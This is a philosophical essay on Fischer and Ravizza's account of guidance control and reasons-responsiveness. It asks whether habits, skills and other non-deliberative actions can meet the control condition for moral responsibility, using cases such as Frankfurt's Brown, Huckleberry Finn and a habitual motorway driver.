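# Responsiveness to reasons without deliberation, and control over the traits behind action

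## Guidance control and what it asks of an agent

A person is morally responsible for an action when others may fairly praise or blame her for it. Philosophers have usually tied responsibility to some form of control. People are responsible for what they do on purpose, but not for a sneeze or a seizure. The clearest examples of control are deliberate choices, as when someone weighs the reasons for and against giving five per cent of her salary to charity, decides to give it, and does.

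Most conduct seems to involve no deliberation. A nurse notices that a patient is frightened and softens her voice. A man interrupts the same colleague for the fourth time in a meeting. Neither of them weighs anything beforehand, yet people thank the nurse and resent the man. If responsibility requires control, then either control can exist without deliberation or much everyday praise and blame is mistaken. Character raises a related difficulty. The man may interrupt because he is arrogant, and his arrogance may keep affecting his behavior in the same way whatever reasons there are against it. In that case, any control he has would have to be control over the trait itself, such as how he came to have it, whether he keeps it, or when he lets it show.

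John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out one of the most developed theories of the control that responsibility needs in their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They call it guidance control, and hold that a person has it when her action comes from her own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons.

### Guidance without alternatives

The term "guidance control" comes from driving. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) describes a driver who wants to turn right, signals, turns the wheel and guides the car round the corner, thereby exercising guidance control. In an ordinary car the driver could also have gone left, and Fischer calls this further power regulative control. He then imagines that the steering has a hidden fault, so that the car would have gone right whichever way the driver turned the wheel. Since the driver only tries to go right, the fault plays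 no part in what happens. The driver guides the car exactly as before, but could not have made it go anywhere else.

A defender of regulative control can answer that this driver still has alternatives, because the driver could have decided to go left, or tried to. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt published a kind of example that removes these alternatives too. Fischer gives a version in Fischer (2021), *Zdolność reagowania na racje a odpowiedzialność moralna*, the Polish edition of a paper from 1987. Brown is about to murder his neighbour. A villain who also wants the neighbour dead has put a device in Brown's brain that monitors his thinking. If Brown began to decide against the murder, the device would make him decide in favour of it and carry it out. Brown thinks the matter over and kills his neighbour without wavering, so the device only monitors him. He could not have done otherwise, but he seems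 responsible, since he reasoned and acted just as he would have without the device.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry sets out the main objection to that verdict as a dilemma. If some earlier sign guarantees what Brown will decide, then determinism seems to hold in the story, and a philosopher who thinks that determinism rules out responsibility will not grant that Brown is responsible. If nothing guarantees it, then Brown may have had an alternative, even if it was only the chance to begin deciding differently.

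Fischer replies that so small an alternative is a mere "flicker of freedom", too slight to make anyone responsible. In Fischer (2006), *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, he supports this with a thought experiment. An agent has no alternatives at all, and we suppose that she is therefore not responsible. We then add to the story a possible turn of events in which she would have blushed involuntarily and so triggered an intervention. It is hard to believe that this addition makes her responsible. Fischer concedes that such considerations are intuitive and fall short of a strict argument, which seems the right way to take the Frankfurt cases generally. His account of guidance control does not depend on them, however. He notes that the philosopher Carl Ginet suggests that someone who thinks responsibility needs indeterminism could accept the core of the account and add that requirement.

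If Brown is responsible, the explanation must lie in how his action came about. It came from ordinary practical reasoning. Had the device fired, the same killing would have come from electronic stimulation of his brain, and nobody would blame Brown for that. Fischer uses the word "mechanism" for the way in which an action comes about, and he does not mean a part of the brain or a piece of machinery. (Philosophers disagree about when two actions come from the same mechanism; Fischer relies on intuitions about clear cases.)

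Fischer therefore holds fixed the kind of mechanism that actually operated, varies the reasons, and considers what the agent would recognise and do. Brown, reasoning normally, might have given up the plan if he had learned that two police officers were sitting in his neighbour's kitchen. If so, his reasoning responds to reasons, even though the device in his head meant that he could not have done otherwise. Fischer explains that possible cases like this one, though not open to Brown, matter because they help to describe the actual process. Similarly, a wine glass in a well-padded box is fragile even though nothing can break it there, because what would happen to it on a stone floor is a fact about the glass as it is now.

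### How much responsiveness is enough

Fischer first considered a demanding standard for how responsive a mechanism must be, called strong reasons-responsiveness. It concerns the situation most like the actual one in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise and the same kind of mechanism operates. The mechanism is strongly reasons-responsive if the agent would then recognise the reason, choose in line with it and act on the choice. An agent can fail at any of these steps. Fischer mentions people with delusions who do not see the reasons there are, people with compulsions or phobias who see them but cannot choose accordingly, and people who choose but cannot carry out the choice.

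An example from Fischer and Ravizza's book, in which Jennifer goes to a basketball game, shows why requiring strong responsiveness is too strict. In the 1987 paper, Fischer tells the story about himself. He has good reason to go, but he would have gone even if a publication deadline had given him sufficient reason to stay at home. The problem is clearer when the deadline is real and Jennifer goes against her better judgement. She sees the reason to stay at home and does not act on it, so her mechanism is not strongly responsive. But nobody has hypnotised or drugged her, and she seems to go freely and to be responsible for going. The same is true of a man who steals a book from a shop while knowing that it is wrong and that the staff will catch him. Requiring strong responsiveness would excuse everyone who knowingly acts against sufficient reason, though these are the people others most readily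 blame. Fischer still treats strong responsiveness as sufficient for responsibility, and he thinks that someone whose actions follow reasons so closely shows great virtue.

His next proposal was much more lenient. A mechanism is weakly reasons-responsive if, in at least one possible case, however unlike the actual one, the same kind of mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent does otherwise. Jennifer's practical reasoning meets this condition. The deadline does not move her, but she would stay at home if a ticket cost a thousand dollars. The thief's mechanism also meets it, provided that he would leave the book alone if taking it meant the death of his family. If he would steal it even then, Fischer thinks, the mechanism rules out responsibility.

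Responding to a reason in one possible case is not enough for responsibility. Ferdinand Schoeman gave Fischer an example that Fischer recorded in a footnote as a problem for his own view. A man kills several passengers on the Staten Island ferry with a sabre, and he would have held back only if he had known that it was Friday, a holiday. This man responds to a reason in one possible case, but he is so deeply irrational that it makes little sense to hold him responsible. Adding more reasons that are just as absurd does not help. Michael McKenna imagines Edwina, who would leave Edward without help only if he were wearing a Yankees cap, had just sung a Beatles song, or smelled of garlic.

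What the killer lacks is any sensible grasp of what counts as a reason. Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, the online edition of their book's third chapter, therefore separate two capacities and set a higher standard for one than for the other. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise the reasons there are. Reactivity is the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choice and action. Moderate reasons-responsiveness combines a demanding standard of receptivity with a lenient standard of reactivity. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, spell out the two conditions in full:

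- Regular receptivity: there are possible cases in which the same kind of mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises that reason; and these cases together form an understandable pattern. Some of the reasons she recognises must be moral ones.
- Weak reactivity: in at least one possible case in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, she chooses and does otherwise for that reason. The reason need not be moral.

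Their example of a broken pattern is a concert-goer who pays $50 for a ticket and would see a price of $5 million, but not $6 million, as a sufficient reason not to buy. Unless some story makes sense of this, she does not understand how a high price bears on buying a ticket, and her recognition of the reason at $5 million counts for little. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) quotes the book's definition, which requires the pattern to be understandable to an onlooker who knows the agent's own values and beliefs. Unusual values therefore do not disqualify anyone. The killer on the ferry fails because no such onlooker could see why a Friday should count as a reason when the passengers' lives do not. Jennifer passes because she knows what a deadline is and what it gives her reason to do.

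In their book, Fischer and Ravizza call the condition on recognition "regular" receptivity, though some later summaries call it "strong". Strong receptivity would suggest an agent who never misses a sufficient reason, whereas Fischer and Ravizza allow that everyone makes some mistakes and leave it to judgement how much regularity to require.

Fischer and Ravizza hold that one case is enough for reactivity, though not for receptivity, because reactivity is "all of a piece": a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to all of them. On this view, if Jennifer would stay at home to save a thousand dollars, she could also have stayed at home for the deadline. Their claim about reactivity is probably the most disputed in the theory. Coates and Swenson show how little the reactivity condition requires. Marcia has promised to meet a friend at the airport, but she is depressed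 and does not get off the couch. She would get up if the flat were on fire, or if someone credible offered her a million dollars to go out for an hour, so she meets the condition. Thomas breaks the same promise because one of his favourite films is on television, and he meets it too. It seems wrong to regard them as equally responsible. Coates and Swenson propose that responsibility comes in degrees, and that an agent is more responsible the closer the actual situation is to the cases in which the agent would have acted on a sufficient reason. McKenna would require more than one such case. Fischer wrote in his 2010 précis that he could, if necessary, give up the claim that reactivity is all of a piece and keep his main conclusions.

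Todd and Tognazzini find a gap in what Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires for recognising reasons. Suppose Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but no argument or evidence would get him to see that yours is too. His recognition of reasons is regular enough overall, and he often acts on the reasons he sees, so the theory implies that he has guidance control when he slaps you, even though he could not have recognised your pain as a reason against it. Fischer and Ravizza could answer that such a pattern of recognition makes no sense, but then Tony would not be responsible for slapping anyone else either, although he sees why he should not. Insisting that a person who can see one reason of a given type can see them all does not help either, since Tony might be blind to a whole type, such as every reason that has to do with pain.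 Todd and Tognazzini conclude that the theory must also require that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually present. This condition matters for character because many bad traits are blind spots of this kind in people who otherwise reason well.

### Making the mechanism one's own

Responsiveness alone does not give guidance control. A hypnotist or a secret manipulator could install in someone a process that responds to reasons very well, and she would still not be responsible for the resulting actions. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require that the mechanism be the agent's own, which it becomes when she takes responsibility for it. She seldom does this in a single act. Fischer writes that, in the course of a moral education, a child comes to believe that her choices make a difference to the world and that other people may fairly respond to them with gratitude or resentment. *Responsibility,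 Rationality and Judgment* (Williams 2018) reports Fischer and Ravizza's further requirement that these beliefs rest appropriately on evidence, which excludes beliefs that a manipulator has implanted. Once she has formed these beliefs, the mechanisms from which she ordinarily acts are her own. Ownership thus depends on how she sees herself and on her history. Critics have challenged both points, for instance with the case of Phil, who thinks moral responsibility is a useful myth. *Replies* (Fischer and Ravizza 2000) discusses this case.

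### Responsibility, blame and earlier choices

On Fischer's view, a responsible agent is a suitable candidate for praise or blame, and whether she deserves either depends on whether she acted well or badly. She can be responsible for going to a basketball game, for example, even though going may be morally neutral. Fischer also describes two bank tellers who hand over money at gunpoint. One acts from a literally irresistible impulse to comply and is not responsible. The other feels no such impulse and is responsible, but that doesn't mean he did anything wrong. Blame also depends on what the agent could be expected to know. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person flips a switch and causes an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She may have had full control of her hand, but her ignorance can still clear her of blame. Responsibility has separate requirements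 for control and knowledge, and guidance control concerns only the first.

Sometimes an agent is to blame for an action although she had no guidance control when she performed it. Suppose a man drinks all evening, knowing that he will drive home. At the wheel, he is too drunk to notice a red light or a woman on the crossing, and he hits her. If we judge his control only by the process that was running at that moment, he may well have lacked it. People blame him anyway, because he was sober when he started to drink and could see where it would lead. He is directly responsible for ordering the first drinks, and his responsibility for the collision is derivative, meaning that it rests on his responsibility for something earlier. Philosophers call the step back from the later event to the earlier choice "tracing". The same distinction applies to character, and Schlee (2024), in *Responsibility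 for Character Traits*, argues separately for direct and indirect responsibility for traits.

### Non-reflective mechanisms and traits

Moderate responsiveness is defined in terms of recognising reasons and acting on them, and a person can do both without deliberating. Fischer and Ravizza allow for this in the book. Williams quotes their phrase "nonreflective mechanisms of various kinds" and gives well-formed habits as an example. A person can return a lost wallet honestly, for instance, without thinking about honesty. A non-reflective mechanism is a process that produces an action without explicit deliberation at the time. It may have developed through years of thought and practice, as when a pianist plays a piece she knows well. Such a process may or may not respond to reasons.

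A trait is a lasting disposition to notice, feel, think or act in certain ways. Schlee observes that when we call a friend just, we explain what she has done, predict what she will do, and judge her for the better. A mechanism operates on an occasion, while a trait may last for decades and work through many mechanisms. Arrogance can make a man interrupt before he has thought, and it can also supply the premises when he reasons carefully about whose advice to take. A trait is non-responsive if, once in place, it operates in the same way whatever reasons there are against it. A person may therefore act from a responsive mechanism and a non-responsive trait at the same time. It is less clear that guidance control can be control over the trait itself. In 2006 Fischer wrote that he and Ravizza had tried to give one account for actions, omissions, consequences, emotions and character traits. Four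 years later he wrote, more cautiously, that the account would "perhaps" extend to emotions and character traits.

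## Responding to reasons without deliberating

A doctor taps a patient's knee and the leg swings. An hour later the patient walks home by her usual route without thinking about where to turn. She deliberates in neither case, but she could have changed her route and could not have kept her leg still. Behaviour without deliberation comes in at least six kinds, which differ in how far reasons can affect them:

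- Reflex: the swing of the leg when the doctor taps the knee. The tap produces the movement, whatever reasons there are against it.
- Tic: a blink, twitch or sound that someone repeats without meaning to. Some people can hold a tic back for a while, but they cannot simply decide to be rid of it.
- Habit: something that repetition has made automatic, such as reaching for the hook where one's keys usually hang. People can usually override a habit when they notice a reason to.
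- Skilled action: something learned through practice that keeps adjusting to circumstances, as a basketball player's movements do.
- Impulse: a sudden urge that someone acts on without weighing it, as when a shopper picks up a chocolate bar at the till. It needs no history of repetition, and it may be easy or impossible to resist.
- Unreflective perception of what a situation calls for: someone sees a blind man waiting at the kerb and offers him her arm, without asking herself what she should do.

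One action can belong to several of these kinds. The nurse who softens her voice perceives that her patient is frightened, and she also uses a skill.

Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, draws the important division for questions of responsibility between habits and compulsions. A behaviour is a compulsion if the person cannot do anything about it. People lose patience with someone who bites his nails, but they do not resent a nervous tic, and their resentment of a smoker fades when they learn that he has tried patches, gum and hypnosis without success. Habit does not excuse people in this way, so a British driver who leaves the ferry at Calais and keeps driving on the left is to blame for it, however long she has had the habit. Pollard's examples suggest that acting out of habit is not a form of reflex, although many people regard it as one, as Owens (2017) observes in *Habitual agency*.

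### Deliberating, being aware of a reason, and stating it

To deliberate is to weigh reasons consciously before acting. A person can be aware of a reason, or able to state it afterwards, without having deliberated, though people often confuse these with deliberation. In *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, Kalis and Ometto (2019) describe a cook who reaches for an onion. If asked why, she can answer at once that she is cutting onions for a risotto, which is for Christmas dinner. She need not have thought about any of this before she reached. Kalis and Ometto follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that a person acts intentionally when she knows what she is doing and why, without having to observe herself to find out. The cook has this knowledge for as long as she is cooking, just as people know many things they are not thinking about.

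People can also act in a way that fits the situation and still explain their actions badly. Ball players who run to the right spot for a catch may report that the ball is falling at a constant speed when it is accelerating. The philosopher Michael Brownstein takes such reports as evidence that skilled agents often make up their reasons. Kalis and Ometto answer that the players are wrong about the physics but still know they are running there to catch the ball.

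A person may be aware only of a fact that is a reason to act, or also aware that it is a reason. Someone can see that it is raining and take an umbrella because of it, without also thinking that the rain is a reason to take one. Hofmann (2024), in *Rationality and Reflection*, regards this as the ordinary way of responding to reasons. Much of the disagreement about non-reflective action is over whether a person must have that further thought, or at least be able to have it, to respond to a reason.

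### The central argument

The case for saying that non-reflective processes can respond to reasons has two premises:

1. Whether a process responds to reasons depends on what the agent would recognise and do, acting from the same kind of process, if the reasons were different.
2. Facts about what she would recognise and do can hold on an occasion when she does not deliberate.
3. So a process that involves no deliberation can respond to reasons.

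The first premise comes from Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsiveness. Frankfurt's example of a driver who lets his car coast downhill, which Pollard quotes, supports the second. The driver is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, so he does nothing, but the car still moves under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene. The conclusion is only that a non-reflective process can respond to reasons, so each habit or skill must still pass the test individually. Guidance control also requires that the mechanism be the agent's own.

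A woman drives home along the same motorway every evening. Tonight she is listening to the radio, and she moves into her usual exit lane without thinking about it. She would have driven on to the next exit if a barrier had closed this one, if a police officer had waved her past, or if she had seen smoke rising from the slip road. Anyone who knows what exits are for can understand this pattern, so her receptivity is regular. She would act on the reasons she recognised, so she is also reactive. She therefore meets Fischer and Ravizza's standard without considering any reasons, assuming that the same mechanism operates in all these cases. One could object that in the imagined cases her attention would return and take over.

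Now suppose the sight of the exit triggered a reflex in her, like a tap on the knee, so that she would have steered straight into the barrier. Her behaviour tonight would look the same, but the process behind it would not respond to reasons. Kalis and Ometto retell a similar story about real Soviet soldiers, who landed in Cuba on a secret mission and, without thinking, marched away in perfect formation.

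Reasons that the driver cannot see from the road are a harder test. Suppose she has promised to collect her daughter from a station beyond the exit. She may well turn off anyway and remember the promise only when she gets home. Psychologists usually define a habit as a learned response that is triggered by a cue in the surroundings and unaffected by short-term changes in a person's goals. Kalis and Ometto's example is a runner who reaches for her shoes at nine o'clock although she injured her knee the day before. On that definition, habits are partly unresponsive to reasons. Kalis and Ometto use a wider definition, which covers any response that does not depend on deliberation, working memory or effort. Forgetting the promise once does not put the driver below Fischer and Ravizza's standard, which allows for mistakes. But if a change of plan never made any difference to her habit, the habit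 would be unresponsive to a whole type of reason, and she would be like Todd and Tognazzini's Tony, who could not see other people's pain as a reason.

Pollard reaches a similar account from the study of habit. He says that a person has "rational intervention control" over a behaviour when she has the capacities to notice that there is good reason to intervene and to intervene appropriately. These two capacities closely resemble receptivity and reactivity. On his habitual walk to work, for example, Pollard makes small adjustments for rain or a crowd on the pavement, but he would drop the habit for the day if there were a flood or he had a broken leg. If he failed to notice such things, people could fairly call him negligent.

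Pollard nevertheless disagrees with Fischer and Ravizza about alternatives. He discusses a version of their driving example in which an instructor with a second set of controls replaces the faulty steering. Pollard replies that guiding a car carefully includes being ready to correct it, and so includes some power to do otherwise. He adds that the instructor deserves some of the credit for the smooth turn. Fischer can answer the first point as he does for Brown: the driver's readiness to correct the car is part of how she actually steers, even if no other route was open to her. The woman on the motorway has control on both accounts.

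### Why deliberation cannot always come first

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that people must be able to respond to some reasons without deliberating, because people also deliberate for reasons. A woman with a job offer, for example, might begin to think it over because the decision matters, turn from the salary to the commute because she has small children, and stop at noon because the offer is about to lapse. If she could do these things for reasons only after deliberating about whether to do them, that earlier deliberation would also have to be for reasons. It would then need another before it, and so on, so she could never begin. One therefore cannot resist the central argument by insisting that every action for a reason must have deliberation somewhere behind it.

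Arpaly and Schroeder think that a weaker view, on which it is enough that the person could have deliberated, has the same kind of problem. They conclude that deliberation is a valuable tool that people use through non-deliberative capacities.

The regress argument assumes that people deliberate for reasons. If deliberation simply started and stopped, it would make no sense to criticise the woman for spending the whole morning on the colour of the office walls. The regress argument therefore seems sound, but it proves less than the central argument needs, because the processes that steer deliberation might be of a special kind that doesn't include a driver's habit.

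Gilbert Ryle used a related regress argument against the view that acting intelligently means applying knowledge of facts. *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* (2016) reports a majority view that Carl Ginet had basically shown by 1975 that such arguments fail. Ginet argued that a person can use what she knows without first calling it to mind, as when she turns a doorknob to leave a room. Because this reply denies that an earlier act of thought is needed, it can't be used to defend the view that deliberation must come first.

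### Skill and virtue

Julia Annas develops an old comparison between virtue and skill. A beginner at the piano has to think about where to put her fingers. An expert no longer has to, but she still plays intelligently, adjusting to the instrument and the other players, and she keeps improving. Annas thinks that people become kind or honest in much the same way. A kind person sees what someone needs and responds at once with understanding, which separates her kindness from routine. Peter Railton likewise holds that jazz improvisers and basketball players use their intelligence fully while they play.

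How much the comparison proves depends on which part of a skill one considers. Luthra (2013), in *Embodied Rational Agency*, looks at fine details, such as the movements of a violinist's fingers. The violinist often cannot discover by reflection how she produces these movements, and has to learn them by practice. When they go wrong, people call her clumsy rather than unreasonable. Luthra concludes that the capacities behind these details are not rational. The violinist still controls the details as an agent, since she can be proud of them and may owe the other players an apology when she fumbles.

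Luthra makes the same point about treating people well. Someone who wants to comfort a grieving friend needs good values, but she also needs the right tone of voice and way of looking at him, and her intention to be kind does not specify these. Skill is therefore good evidence that control does not require deliberation, but weaker evidence that everything we control without deliberating responds to reasons.

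Hubert Dreyfus denies that reasons have any part in skilled action. He points out that an athlete who starts to think about how her hand throws the ball may throw it worse, and that people in a lift stand a suitable distance apart without thinking about it. In his view, the situation draws the right response from an experienced person, and Aristotle's practical wisdom works the same way. *Two Forms of Deliberation*, a comparison of Dreyfus with John McDowell, objects that Dreyfus makes it hard to see how a wise person could be accountable for what she does. It also objects that he concludes from cases where reflection spoils a skill that reflection can have no part in any skilled action.

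Dreyfus thinks of a reason as a general rule that someone applies in a detached way. In the central argument, a reason is just a fact that counts for or against an action. A person who sees that a blind man needs help crossing the road, and helps him, responds to a reason in that sense even if she never thinks of a rule.

### Huckleberry Finn

The driver and the pianist would presumably approve of what they do if they stopped to think. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn thinks about what he is doing and disapproves. He is a white boy travelling by raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. He looks for an excuse not to report Jim, finds none, and resolves to turn him in. When he meets two men hunting for escaped slaves, he finds that he can't do it, and tells them that the man on his raft is white.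 He then despises himself for being weak.

Arpaly (2002) holds in *Moral Worth* that a person deserves moral praise for a right action if she does it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not she believes they make it right. On her reading, Huck's time with Jim has given him constant evidence that Jim is a person like himself. Huck never deliberates about this evidence, but it leads him to treat Jim more and more as a friend, and at one point he is surprised to find himself apologising to Jim. His reluctance to betray Jim is largely a response to the fact that Jim is a person, so Huck deserves praise.

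Arpaly contrasts this Huck with one who protects Jim because of a primitive mechanism, like the human tendency to favour animals with big eyes. The second Huck would not be acting for a reason and would deserve no praise. The central argument can explain the difference. The two boys do the same thing on the raft but would behave differently in other cases. The second might protect anything that looked helpless enough and abandon a man who did not.

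Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck acts against his own judgement. For public readings of the episode on a tour that began in 1895, Twain added a line in which Huck cannot tell whether he is doing right or wrong. Holton concludes that Huck is confused, and that his feeling for Jim already strikes him as a moral one. Holton does not rule out that someone could act for moral reasons while quite unaware of doing so, but he thinks it would be surprising and that each supposed case would need its own explanation. For example, Huck knows that he and Jim trust each other, which should give him some idea that protecting Jim is good.

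Arpaly has said that her argument does not depend on what Twain meant. In a later paper, also called *Moral Worth*, she offers a less dramatic case. Ted drinks alcohol but believes it is immoral to do so. His friend Clarissa is in a crisis, and he sees that a drink with him would help her relax and talk. He buys the drinks because he cares about her wellbeing, even though he believes it is wrong.

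On both readings of the novel, Huck deliberates and concludes that he should betray Jim, but something else stops him. The story therefore supports the claim that people can respond to reasons without arriving at the response by deliberation. Only Arpaly's reading supports the stronger claim that they can do so without recognising the reason as a moral one. Ted's case supports it too, if people like Ted exist, and Arpaly makes it plausible that they are common.

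### Matching reasons and acting for them

The central argument's first premise may be too weak, because behaviour can fit the reasons without the person acting for them. Donald Davidson described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His reason caused his grip to loosen, and the loosening fits the reason, but he did not let go for that reason.

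Kalis and Ometto use this example against Railton and Arpaly, who allow that people can act for reasons through unconscious processes. Philosophers usually exclude the climber by requiring that the reason lead to the action through practical reasoning, or that the person endorse it as a reason. Habits seem to involve neither. Someone who presses this worry accepts that what a person would do in other cases can be settled without deliberation, but denies the first premise, that such facts are enough for responding to reasons.

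Considering more cases answers part of the worry. Suppose the driver would also pass a usable exit because orange cones were stacked on the verge. The colour, rather than the closure, would then be affecting her. Similarly, Kant's shopkeeper charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is profitable. He would stop if fair prices lost him money, so he is not responding to their fairness.

The climber is harder to exclude, since his grip might also have stayed firm if the reasons had been different. Hofmann attributes the fit between reason and behaviour to a competence, usually learned, for doing what one's reasons support. A person responds to a reason when she exercises this competence. The driver has such a competence, but the climber's nerves are not one. The first premise probably needs to include this requirement.

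Zoë Johnson King has argued that if a person has no idea that she is doing something, she does it only by accident. Holton disagrees, and gives the example of steering a bicycle. To turn left, a cyclist first turns the handlebars briefly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean. Most cyclists have no idea that they do this, but it is not an accident, because they have learned to do it reliably when they need to.

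Kalis and Ometto prefer to keep a requirement of awareness but drop the idea that it must come before the action. The climber finds out that his grip has loosened, whereas the cook knows throughout why she is reaching for the onion. Oddly, the runner with the injured knee also acts for a reason on their view, because she reaches for her shoes in order to go running, even though she fails to respond to a much stronger reason against running. A person can therefore act for a reason without being responsive to the reasons that matter most, and guidance control depends on responsiveness.

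Pollard accepts that people acting from habit often do not act for reasons, but he thinks they may still act rationally and be responsible, because they would intervene if they noticed a reason to.

### The demand for reflection

Christine Korsgaard draws a stronger conclusion from the difference between matching a reason and acting for it. As McAninch (2015) explains, she holds that a person acts for a reason only if she is moved by recognising it as a reason. Korsgaard imagines a man whose conditioning makes him put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. Reconditioning him to use a drinks machine would correct his behaviour but make him no more rational. To act for a reason, he has to see for himself how the action serves what he wants. Otherwise the action merely happens in him, and it is hard to see why he should answer for it. Korsgaard would therefore reject the first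 premise too, since a process could vary with the reasons exactly as it should while the person took no part in it.

Railton replies that conditioning could also have produced the man's recognition of the reason. If an action merely happens in him because conditioning produced it, then so does the recognition. He would then need to recognise that he had a reason to recognise the first reason, which starts a regress. Korsgaard tries to stop the regress with principles that everyone who acts at all must follow, such as taking the means to one's ends.

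McAninch thinks this leaves Korsgaard with a dilemma. If following such a principle requires recognising it as a reason, the regress continues. If it doesn't, then people can take an active part in what they do without that kind of recognition, and Korsgaard no longer has grounds for requiring it in ordinary action. This seems a good reply, but it doesn't answer her question of what makes the conditioned man different from a rational one. The best answer may be that his response is so narrow that he would keep putting coins into the machine after it had broken.

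McDowell requires less than Korsgaard does. He requires only that a person be able to step back and judge whether her reason is a good one, but she need not do so every time she acts. The woman on the motorway has this ability, so McDowell can agree that she responds to reasons when she acts from habit. Small children and animals lack it, so in his view they do not respond to reasons as reasons. McDowell therefore accepts the second premise but rejects the first, because he thinks responding to reasons requires an ability to reflect as well as the right pattern of behaviour.

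Hofmann first asks what an unused ability contributes. A bridge's ability to carry a heavy load makes it safe even when nothing is on it, but a football team's ability to score does not win it a match. McDowell, he says, does not explain why rationality is like the safety of the bridge. Hofmann then argues that people often lack the ability altogether. The argument concerns beliefs that come from perception, and runs as follows:

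1. Someone sees a grey object and comes to believe that it is grey. Her reason, on McDowell's view, is that she is genuinely perceiving it.
2. Whether she is genuinely perceiving it or suffering an illusion depends on processes in her visual system that she cannot observe by introspection.
3. So introspection cannot tell her that she has this reason.
4. She could rely on someone else's word, but then perception would no longer give her knowledge independently. She could rely on knowing that the light is good, but she would need perception or someone's word to know that.
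5. So she often cannot recognise her reason as a reason, although everyone agrees that she knows the object is grey.

Hofmann also considers the view that her reason for believing that the object is grey is the fact that it is grey. He replies that she cannot base her belief in a fact on that same fact. He concludes that responding to reasons has two layers. The basic layer is exercising a competence, and reflection is a further achievement that people sometimes add.

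McDowell's reply to the third step is that someone who really is perceiving can know that she is, even though she might be deceived on another occasion. Philosophers of perception have long disputed this. Moreover, Hofmann's argument is about belief and applies only partly to action. The driver may be unable to prove that the barrier is not an illusion, but she can easily recognise that a closed exit is a reason to drive on.

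Hofmann concedes that the ability to recognise one's reasons may be necessary for being responsible, even if it is not necessary for being rational. Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control can make room for this, because taking responsibility for one's mechanisms is already a kind of reflection. But a person does this while growing up and need not repeat it each time she acts.

Neil Levy's objection concerns consciousness rather than reflection. He holds that a person is directly responsible for an action only if she is conscious of the facts that give it its moral significance. She need not be thinking about them, as long as the information is readily available to guide her action. He argues that consciousness makes information available to many parts of the mind at once, so that a person's values and plans can all affect her response. A process that uses information she is not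 conscious of has much less to draw on. Levy can therefore accept the first premise, but he doubts that the second is true often enough to matter when the agent is unconscious of the relevant facts, because such a process will seldom respond to a wide enough range of reasons. How narrow these processes are is partly a question for experiments.

Levy's view gives no reason to doubt that the driver is responsible, since she can see the road ahead and would notice a barrier at once. The man who interrupts his colleague for the fourth time may not realize that he keeps doing it to her, and in that case Levy would say that he is not directly responsible for slighting her. Arpaly's approach leaves more room to blame him. She thinks that a genius who is rude because he is indifferent to "lesser minds" may deserve more blame than someone who is rude because of terrible news, and a man can be indifferent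 to a colleague without knowing it.

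## Which mechanism is being tested when nobody deliberates

The woman on the motorway met Fischer and Ravizza's standard only on the assumption that the same mechanism operates whether the exit is open or blocked by a barrier. On an ordinary evening she changes lanes without thinking. If she saw a barrier, she would probably stop listening to the radio, look hard at the road and decide what to do. This could be described as her habit responding to the barrier, or as deliberation replacing the habit. If deliberation replaces it, we would learn nothing from her sensible reaction about the habit that moves her into the exit lane tonight.

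Both readings are possible because Fischer and Ravizza hold the kind of mechanism fixed, and every process belongs to many kinds. Tonight's lane change came from a habit, from a habit in someone half watching the road, and from a competent adult on her way home. Different possible cases count under each description, so the verdict may differ too. Philosophers call this the problem of individuating mechanisms.

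### The habit, the monitoring and the whole driver

The mechanism could first be described as the habit alone, the learned link between seeing the exit and turning the wheel. This habit has some flexibility, since the driver may let a lorry pass before she moves over without thinking about it. But if the barrier, the police officer or the smoke brings back her attention, the habit no longer controls the car, so those cases don't test it. In most of the remaining cases, the habit continues although she has sufficient reason to stop it, as on the evening when she forgets her daughter at the station. Under this description she fails the test, because her habit adjusts to a few facts about spacing and speed but to none of the moral reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require.

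This result is partly an artefact of how we assign reasons to mechanisms. If we attribute every reason the driver notices to deliberation and every reason she misses to habit, no habit can pass the test. Fischer and Ravizza's book helps a little by refusing to hold fixed any mechanism whose description already guarantees the action, such as "deliberation that leads to giving five per cent of one's salary to charity", because the agent could then never do otherwise. This rule excludes "a habit that runs its course" but allows "a learned link between the exit and the wheel", so a critic who uses the second description can still say that the habit fails.

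The driver is still monitoring the road while she listens to the radio, and a barrier or a flashing light would bring her attention back. Frankfurt's coasting driver and Pollard's idea of intervention control both fit such a person. If the mechanism includes this monitoring, switching to deliberation at the barrier is part of how it normally works. She notices the barrier through the monitored habit, which was running all along, and often she would steer back into her lane without deliberating. Even when she does stop to think, she uses deliberation only to decide what to do. She therefore passes the test, at least for reasons that she can see from the road.

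However, she passes only if she was actually monitoring the road. If a quarrel on the phone had absorbed her so completely that she would have hit the barrier, she would still have had the capacity to watch the road, but it would have played no part in her driving. In *Doing without deliberation*, Levy and Bayne (2004) ask why people often judge automatic actions morally but do not judge what someone does in a state of automatism, such as sleepwalking. Monitoring may be one reason. A driver can decide before she sets off to watch for a new road sign, and can break off her routine when she sees it, whereas a sleepwalker can do neither.

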